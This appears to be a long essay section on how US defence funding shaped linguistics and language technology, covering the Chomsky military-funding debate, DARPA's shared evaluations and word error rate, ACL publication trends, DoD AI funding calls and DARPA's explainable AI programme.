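Knight, a research professor at University College London, argues in *Decoding Chomsky* (2016) and later articles that Chomsky hated the thought of helping the military and therefore made his theories too abstract for anyone to use. If Knight is right, military funding did steer Chomsky's research, since the theory would have developed differently with another sponsor, but it steered him away from the work the Pentagon wanted.

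In two letters to the London Review of Books in 2017, Chomsky dismissed the idea that military funding had shaped his work. *London Review of Books Debate on 'Decoding Chomsky'* (Knight, 2018) reprints both letters. He proposed comparing his work as a graduate student, when he had no military money, with his work in the early years at MIT, when most of the money was military, and with his work after that funding stopped. He wrote that his work had changed "not in the slightest relevant way" and that the same was true of his colleagues. He had begun this line of research as an undergraduate in the 1940s. In the second letter he said that there had been "no pressure at all", and that the department kept appointing and promoting people while it was a centre of resistance to the war.

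Comparing work before, during and after a grant is a sensible test, and few researchers in this debate have offered to take it. But Chomsky was judging his own work, and the result depends heavily on which changes he considered relevant. Even an independent judge who found no change could rule out only adaptation, not selection. Knight also replied, correctly, that scholars who have committed a career to an approach don't drop it when the funding ends, so comparing the work done after the grant proves little.

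openDemocracy's *Chomsky's linguistics and military funding* (2018), by the linguist and historian Frederick Newmeyer, splits Knight's argument in two. Newmeyer thinks Knight is "right on the mark" that the Pentagon had high hopes of using Chomsky's work, and "completely wrong" that Chomsky designed his theories to frustrate it. American linguists had persuaded the military that their methods were useful as early as the Second World War, when the forces needed language manuals. But Newmeyer sees no evidence that a wish to be useless drove the research. In his view Chomsky's theories changed a good deal over sixty years without becoming much more abstract overall.

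Randy Allen Harris, who has written a history of the field's quarrels, is more cautious but equally unconvinced in openDemocracy's *The history of a science*. He points out that only Chomsky could testify to his own motives, and that Chomsky is not a reliable witness. Chomsky told a biographer that his supervisor, Zellig Harris, had paid no attention to his work, but he had earlier written that he discussed all of it with Harris "frequently and in great detail". Randy Harris has a more ordinary explanation for the changes in the theory. Transformations did not work as linguists had hoped, either for computers or for explaining what speakers know, so Chomsky gradually gave them up. And if the early theories were already useless for weapons, a linguist who wanted to thwart the military could have kept them.

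Knight has some evidence that Chomsky was uneasy. In SabrangIndia's *Why Chomsky felt 'guilty most of the time'*, he quotes Bert Green, who ran a project at an Air Force laboratory that let people question a database about baseball in English. Chomsky's wife, Carol, worked on it from 1959, and Green remembered Chomsky as "very nervous" that the project was a cover for voice-activated command systems. In the 1960s Chomsky also considered resigning from MIT because of its part in the Vietnam War. This makes it hard to believe that military funding never troubled him. But discomfort about an employer doesn't show that he decided, even unconsciously, to redesign his theory of grammar, and no document or witness connects the two.

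Knight's weaker claim is more plausible and gets less attention. He says that military interest in computers had shaped the intellectual climate before Chomsky arrived at MIT, making it seem natural to treat language as something a device might generate. Harris confirms that computer scientists took to Chomsky's work at once. Chomsky's test would not detect this influence, because it would already have been present in the "before" period. The influence is also very hard to separate from that of computers themselves, which civilians found exciting too.

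### What a sense of freedom can show

Military sponsors often wanted researchers to feel free. General Eisenhower directed in 1946 that military scientists should have "the greatest possible freedom" in their research, and a 1962 MITRE recruitment advertisement promised "a free and independent scientific environment" along with close work for the Air Force. An Air Force lieutenant who can spend his time on Chaucer is free in any ordinary sense, and the sponsors presumably believed that scientists do better work when left alone. Knight, who quotes both statements in Chomsky and Knight, therefore goes too far in concluding that the Pentagon was creating an illusion.

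Researchers' accounts of their freedom are good evidence about orders and threats, which they would have noticed. When researchers in a department full of opponents of the war remember no interference, there was probably very little. Their accounts are weaker evidence about whether they adapted their work to the available funding. A researcher may drop an idea before it becomes a plan because it seems unlikely to win a grant, and ten years later remember only the project that went ahead.

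Researchers' accounts of whether they felt pressure provide almost no evidence about selection, in which funding changes a field by supporting some researchers more than others. For example, a sponsor might support two of ten linguists, who each hold a different theory, without interfering in their work. Those two train five students each, and the other eight train one each. If the students keep their teachers' theories, the two favoured theories go from 20 per cent of the field to 12 linguists out of 28, or 43 per cent. Nobody has changed their mind or felt any pressure. The two professors and their students can truthfully say that they worked on whatever they liked. The other eight professors might say the same, but also report that they were always short of money.

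## How did defence-run evaluations change language technology?

US defence agencies changed language technologies such as speech recognition, machine translation and software that extracts facts from text, largely by deciding how researchers measured progress. In the mid-1980s DARPA began to build its funding for speech and language research around shared evaluations. Most language researchers, including many who have never held a military grant, now test their systems on common data in a similar way.

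### How sponsors lost faith

In the early Cold War, the armed services and the CIA paid for research on machine translation, mainly because they wanted to read Russian scientific and technical documents. By the 1960s the results were disappointing, and the government agencies sponsoring the work asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories.

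ALPAC's 1966 report led to a collapse in American funding for machine translation. But *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), by Kenneth Church, points out that the committee had not told the government to abandon the subject. The committee recommended funding basic research in linguistics and computational linguistics, which scientists would judge by peer review, and practical work to help translators, which sponsors would judge by speed, cost and quality. John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation whom Church quotes, agreed with ALPAC that the translations were poor and did not appear to justify the money. The sponsors had good reason to stop paying for translation systems, but they acted on the committee's criticism more readily than on its proposals for new spending.

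Pierce then criticised speech recognition in a two-page letter to an acoustics journal in 1969. He complained that the field's results were hard to interpret even when researchers gave statistics, because accuracy fell drastically when conditions changed. He also objected to programs that matched patterns in sound without any scientific account of speech, and called this "artful deception". According to Church, the letter discouraged funding.

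In 1971 ARPA started a programme to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Raj Reddy led the work at Carnegie Mellon, where his doctoral student Bruce Lowerre was the main designer of a system called Harpy, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*. Harpy met the target in 1976, largely because it had to consider only the sentences that a narrow task allowed. DARPA did not fund a successor programme. Heilmeier, by then its director, wanted useful applications, and a system that recognised a thousand words in a laboratory was still far from practical use.

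Researchers had also damaged their own credibility. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019), Church and Hestness describe a "pyramid system" in which each proposal promised more than the last, and researchers declared the old problems solved whenever a grant ended. Before Church published an early paper on part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) in 1988, people told him that tagging and every other problem in syntax had been solved, though no tagger could yet stand up to a credible test. Sponsors who could not check such claims had reason to distrust all of them.

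### Charles Wayne's condition

Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted funding for language technology in the mid-1980s by promising his superiors numbers that would be hard to fake. Church and Hestness compare a funding agency to an estate agent who brings buyers and sellers together. In this case, the buyers were military departments and the sellers were researchers. Some of the departments thought the technology was hopeless, and said that you cannot turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. The researchers complained that the evaluations were like being back in first grade, where you are told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

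In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, credits DARPA with inventing this approach, which he describes as an open competition on a "common task". Researchers in information retrieval, the study of finding documents, had used shared tests since the 1960s, but he recalls that in 1986 the idea was new to many people in speech and language.

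Church has written that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. If so, without Wayne's tests the field would have received very little money, rather than a return to the open-ended grants of the 1960s. Church may be overstating this, because Strategic Computing was already paying for language research, although that programme had demanding targets too.

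### A round of testing

In a typical evaluation, the sponsor first paid people to record speech or collect documents, and others to prepare the correct answers. Teams received most of this material to develop their systems. The organisers kept the rest as a hidden test set. On a fixed date, every team received the test material without the answers, ran its system and returned the output. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, scored many of these tests. The teams then met at a workshop, where everyone could see who had done best and ask how.

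The hidden test set mattered because a program can do well on familiar data by memorising it. The single score also let officials who knew nothing about phonetics compare systems with one another and with the previous year's.

Wayne described the tests in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991). Speech recognition systems transcribed queries and commands from Resource Management, a collection of sentences that people had read aloud. The Air Travel Information System (ATIS) was harder, because people made up their own questions about flights and fares. No machine could yet answer these questions, so the researchers collected realistic examples by having people talk to a simulated system in which a human secretly did part of the work. Teams' systems then had to recognise the words correctly and work out what the traveller wanted from an airline database.

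The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which a Navy research centre set up with DARPA's support, tested whether software could extract facts from text. The 1989 round used Navy operational messages, and the 1991 round used reports from a government service that monitored foreign news media. For each event, a system had to fill in a template. The template for a bombing, for example, might require the date, place, target and group responsible. Organisers scored the completed templates by precision and recall, which DARPA later combined in the F-score for its DEFT programme.

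Researchers had to take the test to attend a MUC workshop, which stopped them from watching their rivals while keeping their own results private. They did not need a DARPA grant, however. Wayne's programme on written language was funding eight groups in 1991, six of them at universities, and many others took part without its money. AT&T likewise volunteered for the speech tests without DARPA funding. DARPA could therefore influence the research of groups it did not fund, at almost no cost to itself.

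### Counting wrong words

The usual measure for speech recognition is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where the system wrote the wrong word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. It then divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

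WER = (S + D + I) / N

Mary Harper, a programme manager at IARPA, used a well-known example in *Babel* (2011). Someone says the six words "it is hard to recognize speech", and a speech recognition system writes "it 's hard to wreck a nice beach".

| Correct transcript | System's transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| it | it | correct |
| is | 's | counted as correct |
| hard | hard | correct |
| to | to | correct |
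| recognize | wreck | substitution |
| – | a | insertion |
| – | nice | insertion |
| speech | beach | substitution |

There are two substitutions and two insertions, so the word error rate is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if a system inserts enough extra words. Harper's count treats "'s" as the same word as "is". A stricter rule would give five errors and a rate of 83 per cent. Teams can therefore compare results only if they use the same scoring rules, which is a good reason to have one organisation do the scoring.

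The word error rate gives every word the same weight, however much it affects the meaning. If a speaker says "the ship is not leaving on Friday", a system that writes "the ship is leaving on Friday" has deleted one word of seven, an error rate of 14 per cent. A system that writes "ship is not leaving Friday" has deleted two, a rate of 29 per cent. The first system scores better, although its transcript reverses the meaning. A laboratory that wanted a good score therefore had more reason to work on frequent small words than on rare words that change the meaning.

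An average score also hides differences between speakers. In *One DODer's View of ARPA Spoken Language Directions* (1994), Calvin Olano, who worked for the Department of Defense at Fort Meade, noted that results varied widely between speakers in tests on sentences from the Wall Street Journal. He wanted researchers to reuse old test data to study these differences, to compare machines with human listeners on nonsense syllables, and to run systems every day on an endless supply of realistic speech. He thought many teams understood their own systems less well than they believed, because they had never run the necessary diagnostic tests. He ended by asking how to encourage more variety and risk-taking.

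Olano's complaint matters because he belonged to the department that was paying. DARPA's tests were narrowing the research in ways that some of its own military customers didn't want. The *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* similarly criticised MUC for scoring performance on one task and not the underlying technology, which let teams gain points from short-cuts that worked only for that task. The study group still credited MUC with advancing the field, partly because it was open to teams that ARPA did not fund.

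### What 13,000 papers show

Before the 1990s, most language researchers outside speech recognition did not test their systems in this way. At a 1990 conference on natural language generation, in which programs write text, none of the 25 papers included a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026). Researchers justified their designs on linguistic or engineering grounds. Church and Hestness say that evaluation sections were unusual in computational linguistics papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

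The most thorough study of this change is *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (2012), by Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland. It uses the online archive of conference papers kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology. The researchers started with about 13,000 papers by 11,000 authors and analysed those from 1980 to 2008.

They first used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. Two senior researchers looked at the 100 groups it produced, threw out 27 that were only grammatical debris, and named the other 73. Next, for every year, the team counted how many people had published in each pair of topics. Years with similar patterns went together. This gave four periods:

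| Years | Main features |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Language understanding, grammars, generation and dialogue |
| 1989–1994 | MUC, ATIS and DARPA's speech and language workshops |
| 1995–2001 | A transition, with no stable pattern |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, sentiment analysis and work in many languages |

The computer found the boundaries between the periods without any information about funding, and the second period closely matches the years of the government's tests. The team also tracked authors as they moved between topics. In the early 1990s, people moved into government-sponsored topics. Some who had worked on MUC then moved on to evaluation measures and experimental methods, while others helped start research on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in text.

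When the tests ended, the field largely stopped publishing on their topics. This is some of the best evidence of steering in the history of language technology. If researchers had studied airline queries because they found them the most interesting problem available, more of them would probably have continued.

#### Who stayed

Anderson and colleagues also measured how many authors remained in the field. They calculated retention by taking two neighbouring three-year periods and dividing the number of people who published in both by the number who published in at least one. Retention rose sharply during the government's tests and fell afterwards, but stayed above its earlier level.

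Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989 to find out who had left. Twenty-five were speech researchers, of whom 16 never published at ACL conferences again after the tests ended. The other nine stayed, mostly by shifting from speech to written language. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the government's sponsorship had a "lasting positive effect" on the field and that a large percentage of the speech scientists remained, although by their own count nearly two-thirds of this prolific group left.

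The archive makes the effect look bigger than it was. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* (2023) traces a peak in speech papers in 1989 to the archive's inclusion of a DARPA workshop, which had 79 papers that year and continued until 1992. DARPA strongly encouraged its grant holders to attend. Some speech researchers who seem to have entered the field in 1989 may therefore have been doing the same work as before, and appear in the archive only because it includes DARPA's workshop. Those who seem to have left may simply have kept publishing at speech conferences. The annual workshop would also have raised retention, since it gave the same funded teams another place to publish every year.

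These problems weaken the evidence that DARPA brought new people into language research permanently, but they do much less to weaken the evidence that DARPA changed research methods. *Putting Natural in Natural Language Processing* concludes that the workshop probably helped cause that change, because it brought speech researchers, who were used to statistics and scores, together with people who studied written language.

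### What researchers remember

Counting papers cannot show whether researchers felt they had a choice. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. About two-thirds worked in universities and the rest in industry.

The older academics remembered a small community in which everybody knew one another. DARPA provided what one of them called "patient money", with no deliverables or statement of work. Researchers showed small demonstrations, and colleagues were impressed if a machine did something no machine had done before. The same interviewee said that DARPA used to fund "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but that this changed after Anthony Tether became director in 2001. Under Tether, the message was "show me the metrics", and the agency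 ran those metrics every year.

The shift probably happened in several steps. Heilmeier was asking for measurable milestones in 1975, and Wayne's tests began about 15 years before Tether arrived. Other interviewees named Wayne and another programme manager, Allen Sears, as important figures. A researcher with a sympathetic programme manager could also have kept patient money for much longer than a colleague nearby. Both the phrase and the account of Tether come from one person, so they are better evidence of how the change felt than of when it happened.

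The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change had helped. Some regretted that sponsors stopped paying for ideas that did not score well immediately. They gave the example of neural networks, which the field neglected until about 2011 and which later became the basis of nearly all language technology. Others said common tests had brought people together to exchange ideas and had helped the field give up elegant methods that did not work.

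Both groups could be right. A yearly test is good at exposing methods that will never work, but it also gives low scores to methods that will take fifteen years to work, because the two kinds perform alike for most of that time. The value of the tests therefore depends on whether another sponsor will fund the methods that score badly. In the United States that sponsor would mostly have been NSF, though its reviewers could see the same scores and might have been put off by them.

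The interviews probably understate the losses. Gururaja and colleagues found many participants through other participants, so they were unlikely to reach people who had given up on the field. One interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because they felt alienated by the focus on machine learning.

### Church's second thoughts

Church has both praised and criticised the tests. He helped to bring statistical methods back into language research, and his 2017 paper *Emerging trends: A tribute to Charles Wayne* credits Wayne with rescuing the field. In his view, the field was worse off before it relied on measurement, because computational linguistics was divided into schools and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the others. Once reviewers trusted numbers, an outsider with a good result could be taken seriously.

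In 2011 Church wrote that his generation had been too successful. They had wanted only to make room for a different kind of work, and now "there is no longer much room for anything else". He thought students should learn the old objections to statistical methods, because the easy problems would run out. Chomsky, for example, had objected in the 1950s that a program that looks only at short runs of words cannot capture a link between words that are far apart.

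Church and Hestness warn that "mindless metrics" could replace the old arguments between schools. They say publication increasingly depends on good numbers, and authors no longer have to explain why a method works. Church thinks automatic testing has delayed progress on part-of-speech tagging for decades. Human judges disagree with one another about as often as a good tagger disagrees with them. An automatic test counts every disagreement as the tagger's mistake, so it can't distinguish a reasonable alternative tag from an error no person would make. Fixing this would require paying people to judge the disputed cases, and few sponsors care enough about tagging to fund this.

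Sponsors did not always get systems that met their needs. The speech researcher Jack Godfrey observed that systems did much better in the standard tests than on the problems that government and industry actually had, a difference Church and Hestness call "Godfrey's gap". The main reason is that a test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, while a real user's recordings come from a different source and often a later date, with new topics and slang.

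### Languages for analysts

The choice of languages shows a defence sponsor's influence fairly directly, because intelligence agencies and companies often want different ones. IARPA planned its Babel programme for cases where an agency has acquired thousands of hours of speech in a language that has suddenly become important. Few of the agency's analysts understand the language, and no speech technology exists for it, so they need a quick way to find the recordings worth translating.

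Harper's 2011 briefing noted that about 330 of the world's more than 7,000 languages had at least a million speakers, and that researchers had studied only a few of them. Babel would provide recordings from several language families, including Niger-Congo, Austronesian and Dravidian, many of them phone calls from streets, bars and moving cars. Each year teams would also face a surprise language, with less and less time to prepare:

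| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages for development | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Share of conversations transcribed | 100% | up to 75% | up to 50% | up to 50% |
| Time to build a system for the surprise language | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |

IARPA chose a measure for its Babel programme to suit its analysts. The main test was searching for keywords in recordings, and the score gave each search term equal weight, however often people said it. Suppose an analyst searches for "meeting", which occurs 99 times, and for a surname that occurs once. A system that finds every "meeting" but misses the surname has found 99 per cent of the occurrences. With no false alarms, it still scores only 0.5 out of 1, because it missed one of the two terms. To do well in Babel, a laboratory therefore had to work on finding rare names, which hardly affect a word error rate.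 Teams could leave out translation and user interface design, because IARPA had ruled both out of scope.

Researchers had shown little interest in such work when it was optional. In 2006 NIST ran a similar keyword test in English, Arabic and Mandarin, and Harper reported that few researchers took part in the non-English tests. This is rare evidence of what researchers choose when no contract decides for them. It suggests that Babel led laboratories to work on languages they would otherwise not have studied, although some may have lacked suitable data in 2006.

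A method for building a speech recogniser from a few hours of recordings is as useful to a community whose language no company considers profitable as it is to the military. But the sponsor's interest affected which parts of the problem got attention. Speakers of a small language might well have preferred a system for dictation or education to one that finds keywords in other people's phone calls.

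### Would the field have changed anyway?

Language research might have become statistical without DARPA. IBM had the methods early. Frederick Jelinek managed its speech recognition group from 1972, and Liberman, in the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, credits him with persuading the field to adopt statistical methods and with promoting competitive evaluation more widely. An analysis that Church cites dates the start of the shift to two 1988 papers, one from IBM and one by Church himself, then at Bell Laboratories. Both papers came from companies and appeared before ATIS and the main MUC rounds.

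Data and computers were improving too. In the early 1980s, a collection of one million words was considered large. By 1993 many laboratories had hundreds of millions, and Church and a colleague called this perhaps the most immediate reason for the revival. Faster machines made it practical to count words on that scale. Fashion may also have played a part. In *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021), Church and Liberman describe repeated swings in the field's methods since the first digital computers, so a swing in the 1990s might have happened without a sponsor.

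These causes were connected to DARPA, however. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022) that researchers founded the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992 because limited access to data was holding the field back. DARPA provided the consortium's start-up money. Statistical methods also suited the new funding conditions. In the same 1993 article, Church and his colleague wrote that the approach was well placed to meet "the recent emphasis on numerical evaluations and concrete deliverables".

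The experience of Bob Moore, a language researcher, shows how DARPA's meetings helped spread IBM's statistical approach. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak at an IBM workshop in 1984 and being sure that the approach could not possibly be useful. About five years later he began to meet Jelinek often, at DARPA's technology meetings and at ACL events, and gradually changed his mind. A reviewer of an early textbook on statistical methods noted that much of the field's foundational work had appeared in the proceedings of DARPA's workshops (*Review of Charniak's "Statistical Language Learning"*).

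Statistical methods would probably have spread through language research without DARPA, but more slowly. The agency was more responsible for the habit of testing systems on common data, because a company has little reason to pay for its rivals' training data or to publish results that show it behind them. DARPA's influence on research topics was its most direct but least lasting effect, as the quick end of work on airline queries shows.

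### Tests without a defence sponsor

Shared tests continued long after DARPA stopped leading them. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes how TREC, a series of document-search tests run by NIST and begun with defence support, expanded into speech, images and question answering. Several of its branches then became independent campaigns. Academic conferences now organise their own competitions, and the company Kaggle runs a huge number of them. Most of these competitions are unrelated to defence.

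Researchers now also enforce benchmark testing themselves, and doctoral students who have never heard of Charles Wayne still need a table of scores to get a paper published. According to Church and Hestness, researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year were soon running their own every hour. Several people interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that a small improvement on a benchmark is the one kind of result that reviewers accept without further justification.

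Once researchers evaluate their own work, they need the sponsor less. Church observed in 2017 that consumer markets were overtaking government as a source of money for language technology, and that Wayne had been so successful that the programme arguably no longer needed him. But Church worried that the field would not appreciate Wayne's contribution until it had lost it, because Wayne had quietly done much more than run competitions.

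## What do defence funding calls now ask AI researchers to study?

Companies now pay for much of the language technology that DARPA once supported, but defence agencies still issue calls for AI research every year. These calls show what the agencies asked for, but they do not show how researchers responded.

### How to read 7,187 calls

Widder and colleagues studied calls that the DoD issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the DoD, and then kept only the PDF documents, which left 7,187. Most of the non-PDF files were budget forms, worksheets and templates.

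There were too many documents to read closely, so the researchers built a searchable database, used a computer to sort passages into 40 topics, and grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that the DoD repeats. They then read three of these series, all labelled as basic research: MURI, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship for professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative for social scientists. They also searched for DARPA documents that mentioned AI, which gave 101 results from March 2010 to June 2023, and concentrated on those that described battlefield uses.

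Close reading can show what officials requested and how the wording of calls changed from year to year, but not how common a request was, because Widder and colleagues chose passages by judgment rather than at random. They describe their results as indicative. They also had no comparable set of NSF calls, so they can't tell which features are specific to defence. They openly criticise military funding, although it partly supports one of them.

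### Military aims in basic research

In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, the DoD invited "blue sky" research and quoted its definition of basic research, which rules out specific applications. It also said that the work should relate to long-term national security needs and that it hoped to train students for the defence workforce. In another call for basic research, the Army Research Office suggested that work on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could help with artillery targeting.

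Widder and colleagues conclude that such calls steer basic research towards military ends. But the wording is at least as consistent with researchers relabelling work they already do, since a professor of optics could copy the sentence about artillery into a proposal. The Army gave a stronger incentive in a call on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", which paid for basic research but offered a way to get extra money for applied work. A laboratory that wanted to grow therefore had reason to change its research plans as well as how it described them.

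Sometimes the topic itself changed. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience section covered the mental performance of sleep-deprived soldiers, and brain–machine interfaces that could help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the section was mostly about how the brain could inspire new kinds of AI, and the interfaces were meant to connect soldiers to AI systems. A neuroscientist who studied brain injuries could not have fitted the later calls just by describing the same work differently.

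### Praise followed by a problem

Officials often praised a method and then named a limitation that justified funding more research. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat. In 2011, for example, MURI staff objected that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people with emotions. In 2021 they praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for succeeding at chess and Go, but doubted it would work on practical problems.

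Researchers do the same in nearly every paper, and a civilian agency also has to explain why a promising method needs more money. The choice of problem is more informative. Several of the calls were for methods that would work in unstable conditions or against opponents who lie and interfere. Armies, banks and email providers all face such opponents.

The calls also became more specific about methods. A 2011 MURI topic did not specify how researchers should model deception. By 2017 staff were naming deep learning, and one 2024 topic was entirely about generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. A revision of the Minerva call changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm popular at the time. Widder and colleagues observe that techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent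 among researchers, which suggests that funders were following researchers. The delay was quite long for generative adversarial networks, which researchers had introduced in 2014.

### From rejecting deep learning to embracing it

Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012. In 2017 and 2018, DoD officials still warned applicants about its "crippling fragility" and doubted that methods needing so much data could control military systems. Several funding calls excluded deep learning entirely.

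From about 2020, officials still mentioned serious weaknesses in the technology, but they treated them as problems to solve rather than reasons to avoid it. In one MURI topic that year, they cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads, although the cars were still in limited trials. In another, in 2021, they predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years.

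Banning a method is about as clear an attempt as a sponsor can make to choose which methods researchers use. However, AI researchers had adopted deep learning years before these officials did, which supports the view that the sponsor follows the field. MURI can hardly have caused a change that its staff resisted. NATO follows the field more openly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that a NATO research group monitors advances in language models, made mainly by companies, and looks for military uses.

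A sponsor that follows research trends can still affect the field, because the alternatives lose a source of support when it moves its money to the method most laboratories already use. A laboratory that won a grant in 2018 because it avoided deep learning would have had a harder time getting funded a few years later.

The DoD was also less united than it appears from these calls. While some of its officials were rejecting deep learning, DARPA was paying university teams to make it easier to understand.

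### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

A neural network can pick out a truck in a photograph without giving a reason that a person could check. This is a problem for an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to report the truck. DARPA began planning a programme on explainable AI (XAI) in 2015 and consulted researchers for a year. Its programme manager, David Gunning, presented the call to applicants in August 2016 in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). He wanted explainable models, interfaces to present the explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation.

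The work began in May 2017 and lasted four years. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. DARPA believed that the most accurate methods tended to be the hardest to explain, and it wanted to improve explanations without losing accuracy. It had three strategies in mind, which Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019):

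- Deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can understand, or trains a second network to produce explanations.
- Interpretable models, such as lists of rules, have a structure that people can follow from the start.
- Model induction treats a finished system as a black box, changes its inputs, and works out an approximate explanation from the outputs.

Researchers had published examples of all three before the programme started, so DARPA was expanding existing lines of research. The teams also had a lot of freedom to choose what to work on. DARPA's two problem areas were intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, but a team led by the University of California, Berkeley, could study autonomous systems using simulated driving and the computer game StarCraft II.

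#### Experiments with 12,700 people

DARPA originally planned to end its explainable AI program with tests on common problems, much as it had in language technology. It dropped this plan because it saw more value in trying different approaches on a wide range of problems, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

The teams tested their explanations on people. The first phase was designed to compare people using a system that explained every decision with people who got partial explanations, no explanations, or an ordinary system that could not explain itself. The teams measured how well people did the task, how well they understood the system, and whether they trusted it only when they should. About 12,700 people took part in the whole programme, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through an online platform.

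Turek, who took over as programme manager in 2019, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were more useful when the system was wrong, and those that took too much effort to understand could make people do worse. Adding explanations didn't always make a system less accurate. One Berkeley technique checked whether a program was relying on the right parts of an image, and raised its accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent when it had to tell similar aircraft apart.

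Gunning and colleagues admit that the psychology team failed to build its planned computational model of how explanation works, a goal that proved "a bridge too far". They also write that the programme "certainly acted as a catalyst" for research inside and outside it, but they had managed, evaluated or supported the programme, so they aren't independent judges of its influence.

Better evidence of steering comes from the same article's complaint that researchers tend to keep to a single discipline and "often need to be pushed to work across domains". DARPA pushed them by requiring computer scientists who might otherwise have tested a program on a standard data set to design psychological experiments. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), participants in the programme recall that finding reasonable measures was one of many challenges in the user studies. This looks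 like adaptation, because the sponsor changed the experiments and not just the way researchers described them.

### Did DARPA create the field?

Research on explainable AI grew quickly around the time of the programme. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers 361 papers on explaining machine learning from twelve leading conferences. Eight date from 2014 and 2015, and the other 353 from the next five years.

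| Year | Papers at the twelve conferences | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | – |
| 2015 | 3 | DARPA begins planning XAI |
| 2016 | Steady rise begins | DARPA issues its call; the EU adopts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| 2017 | Rise continues | DARPA's teams start work in May |
| 2018 | Sharp jump | The GDPR takes effect; DARPA's first formal evaluations |

The rise began before DARPA's teams had done any work, so their research can't have started it, though the 2016 call may have encouraged some people. The teams were also too few to account for most of the later growth. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers from many disciplines. If each of the twelve teams had written 50 of them, a generous guess, they would have produced 600, or about 12 per cent. Any larger effect the programme had must have come through researchers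 outside it.

Researchers had used the term XAI since 2004, but it became popular only after DARPA took it up, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Some of the growth could therefore be existing kinds of work under a new name. The conference count included titles containing either "interpretable" or "explainable", so a switch between those two words would not have affected it, but a switch from an older word such as "visualizing" would have raised it. Jacovi likewise warns that his collection favours papers that use the field's current vocabulary.

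Deep learning itself is one of at least two other explanations for the growth, because it gave researchers powerful systems that nobody could easily interpret. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) says the field became prominent when deep learning came to dominate AI, and treats DARPA's programme as the first sign of this interest.

The other explanation is European law. The GDPR gives people rights over automated decisions about them, which many researchers read as a right to an explanation. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes exponential growth in new methods partly to such rules. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) analysed the words in published articles and found a shift towards "explainable AI" in about 2018, when the GDPR took effect. But DARPA's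 teams were a year into their work by then, so the date fits both explanations. *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) adds a third possible cause, China's national AI plan of 2017.

The fields where the growth happened are slightly more helpful than its timing. Jacovi found especially rapid growth outside computer science in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and medicine is a clear example. Doctors have their own reasons to want explanations, and DARPA's programme ended in 2021.

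The wider field also largely ignored DARPA's most distinctive demand, which was that researchers test their explanations on users. Only about one in five papers in the conference review did so. In speech recognition, any laboratory could adopt DARPA's measure of progress by running a scoring program, but a good user study takes weeks and costs money, and researchers without a DARPA grant could usually publish without doing such a study. DARPA probably made explainable AI grow somewhat faster and gave it its usual name, but deep learning would have created a demand for explanations anyway.

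### Reliability and security

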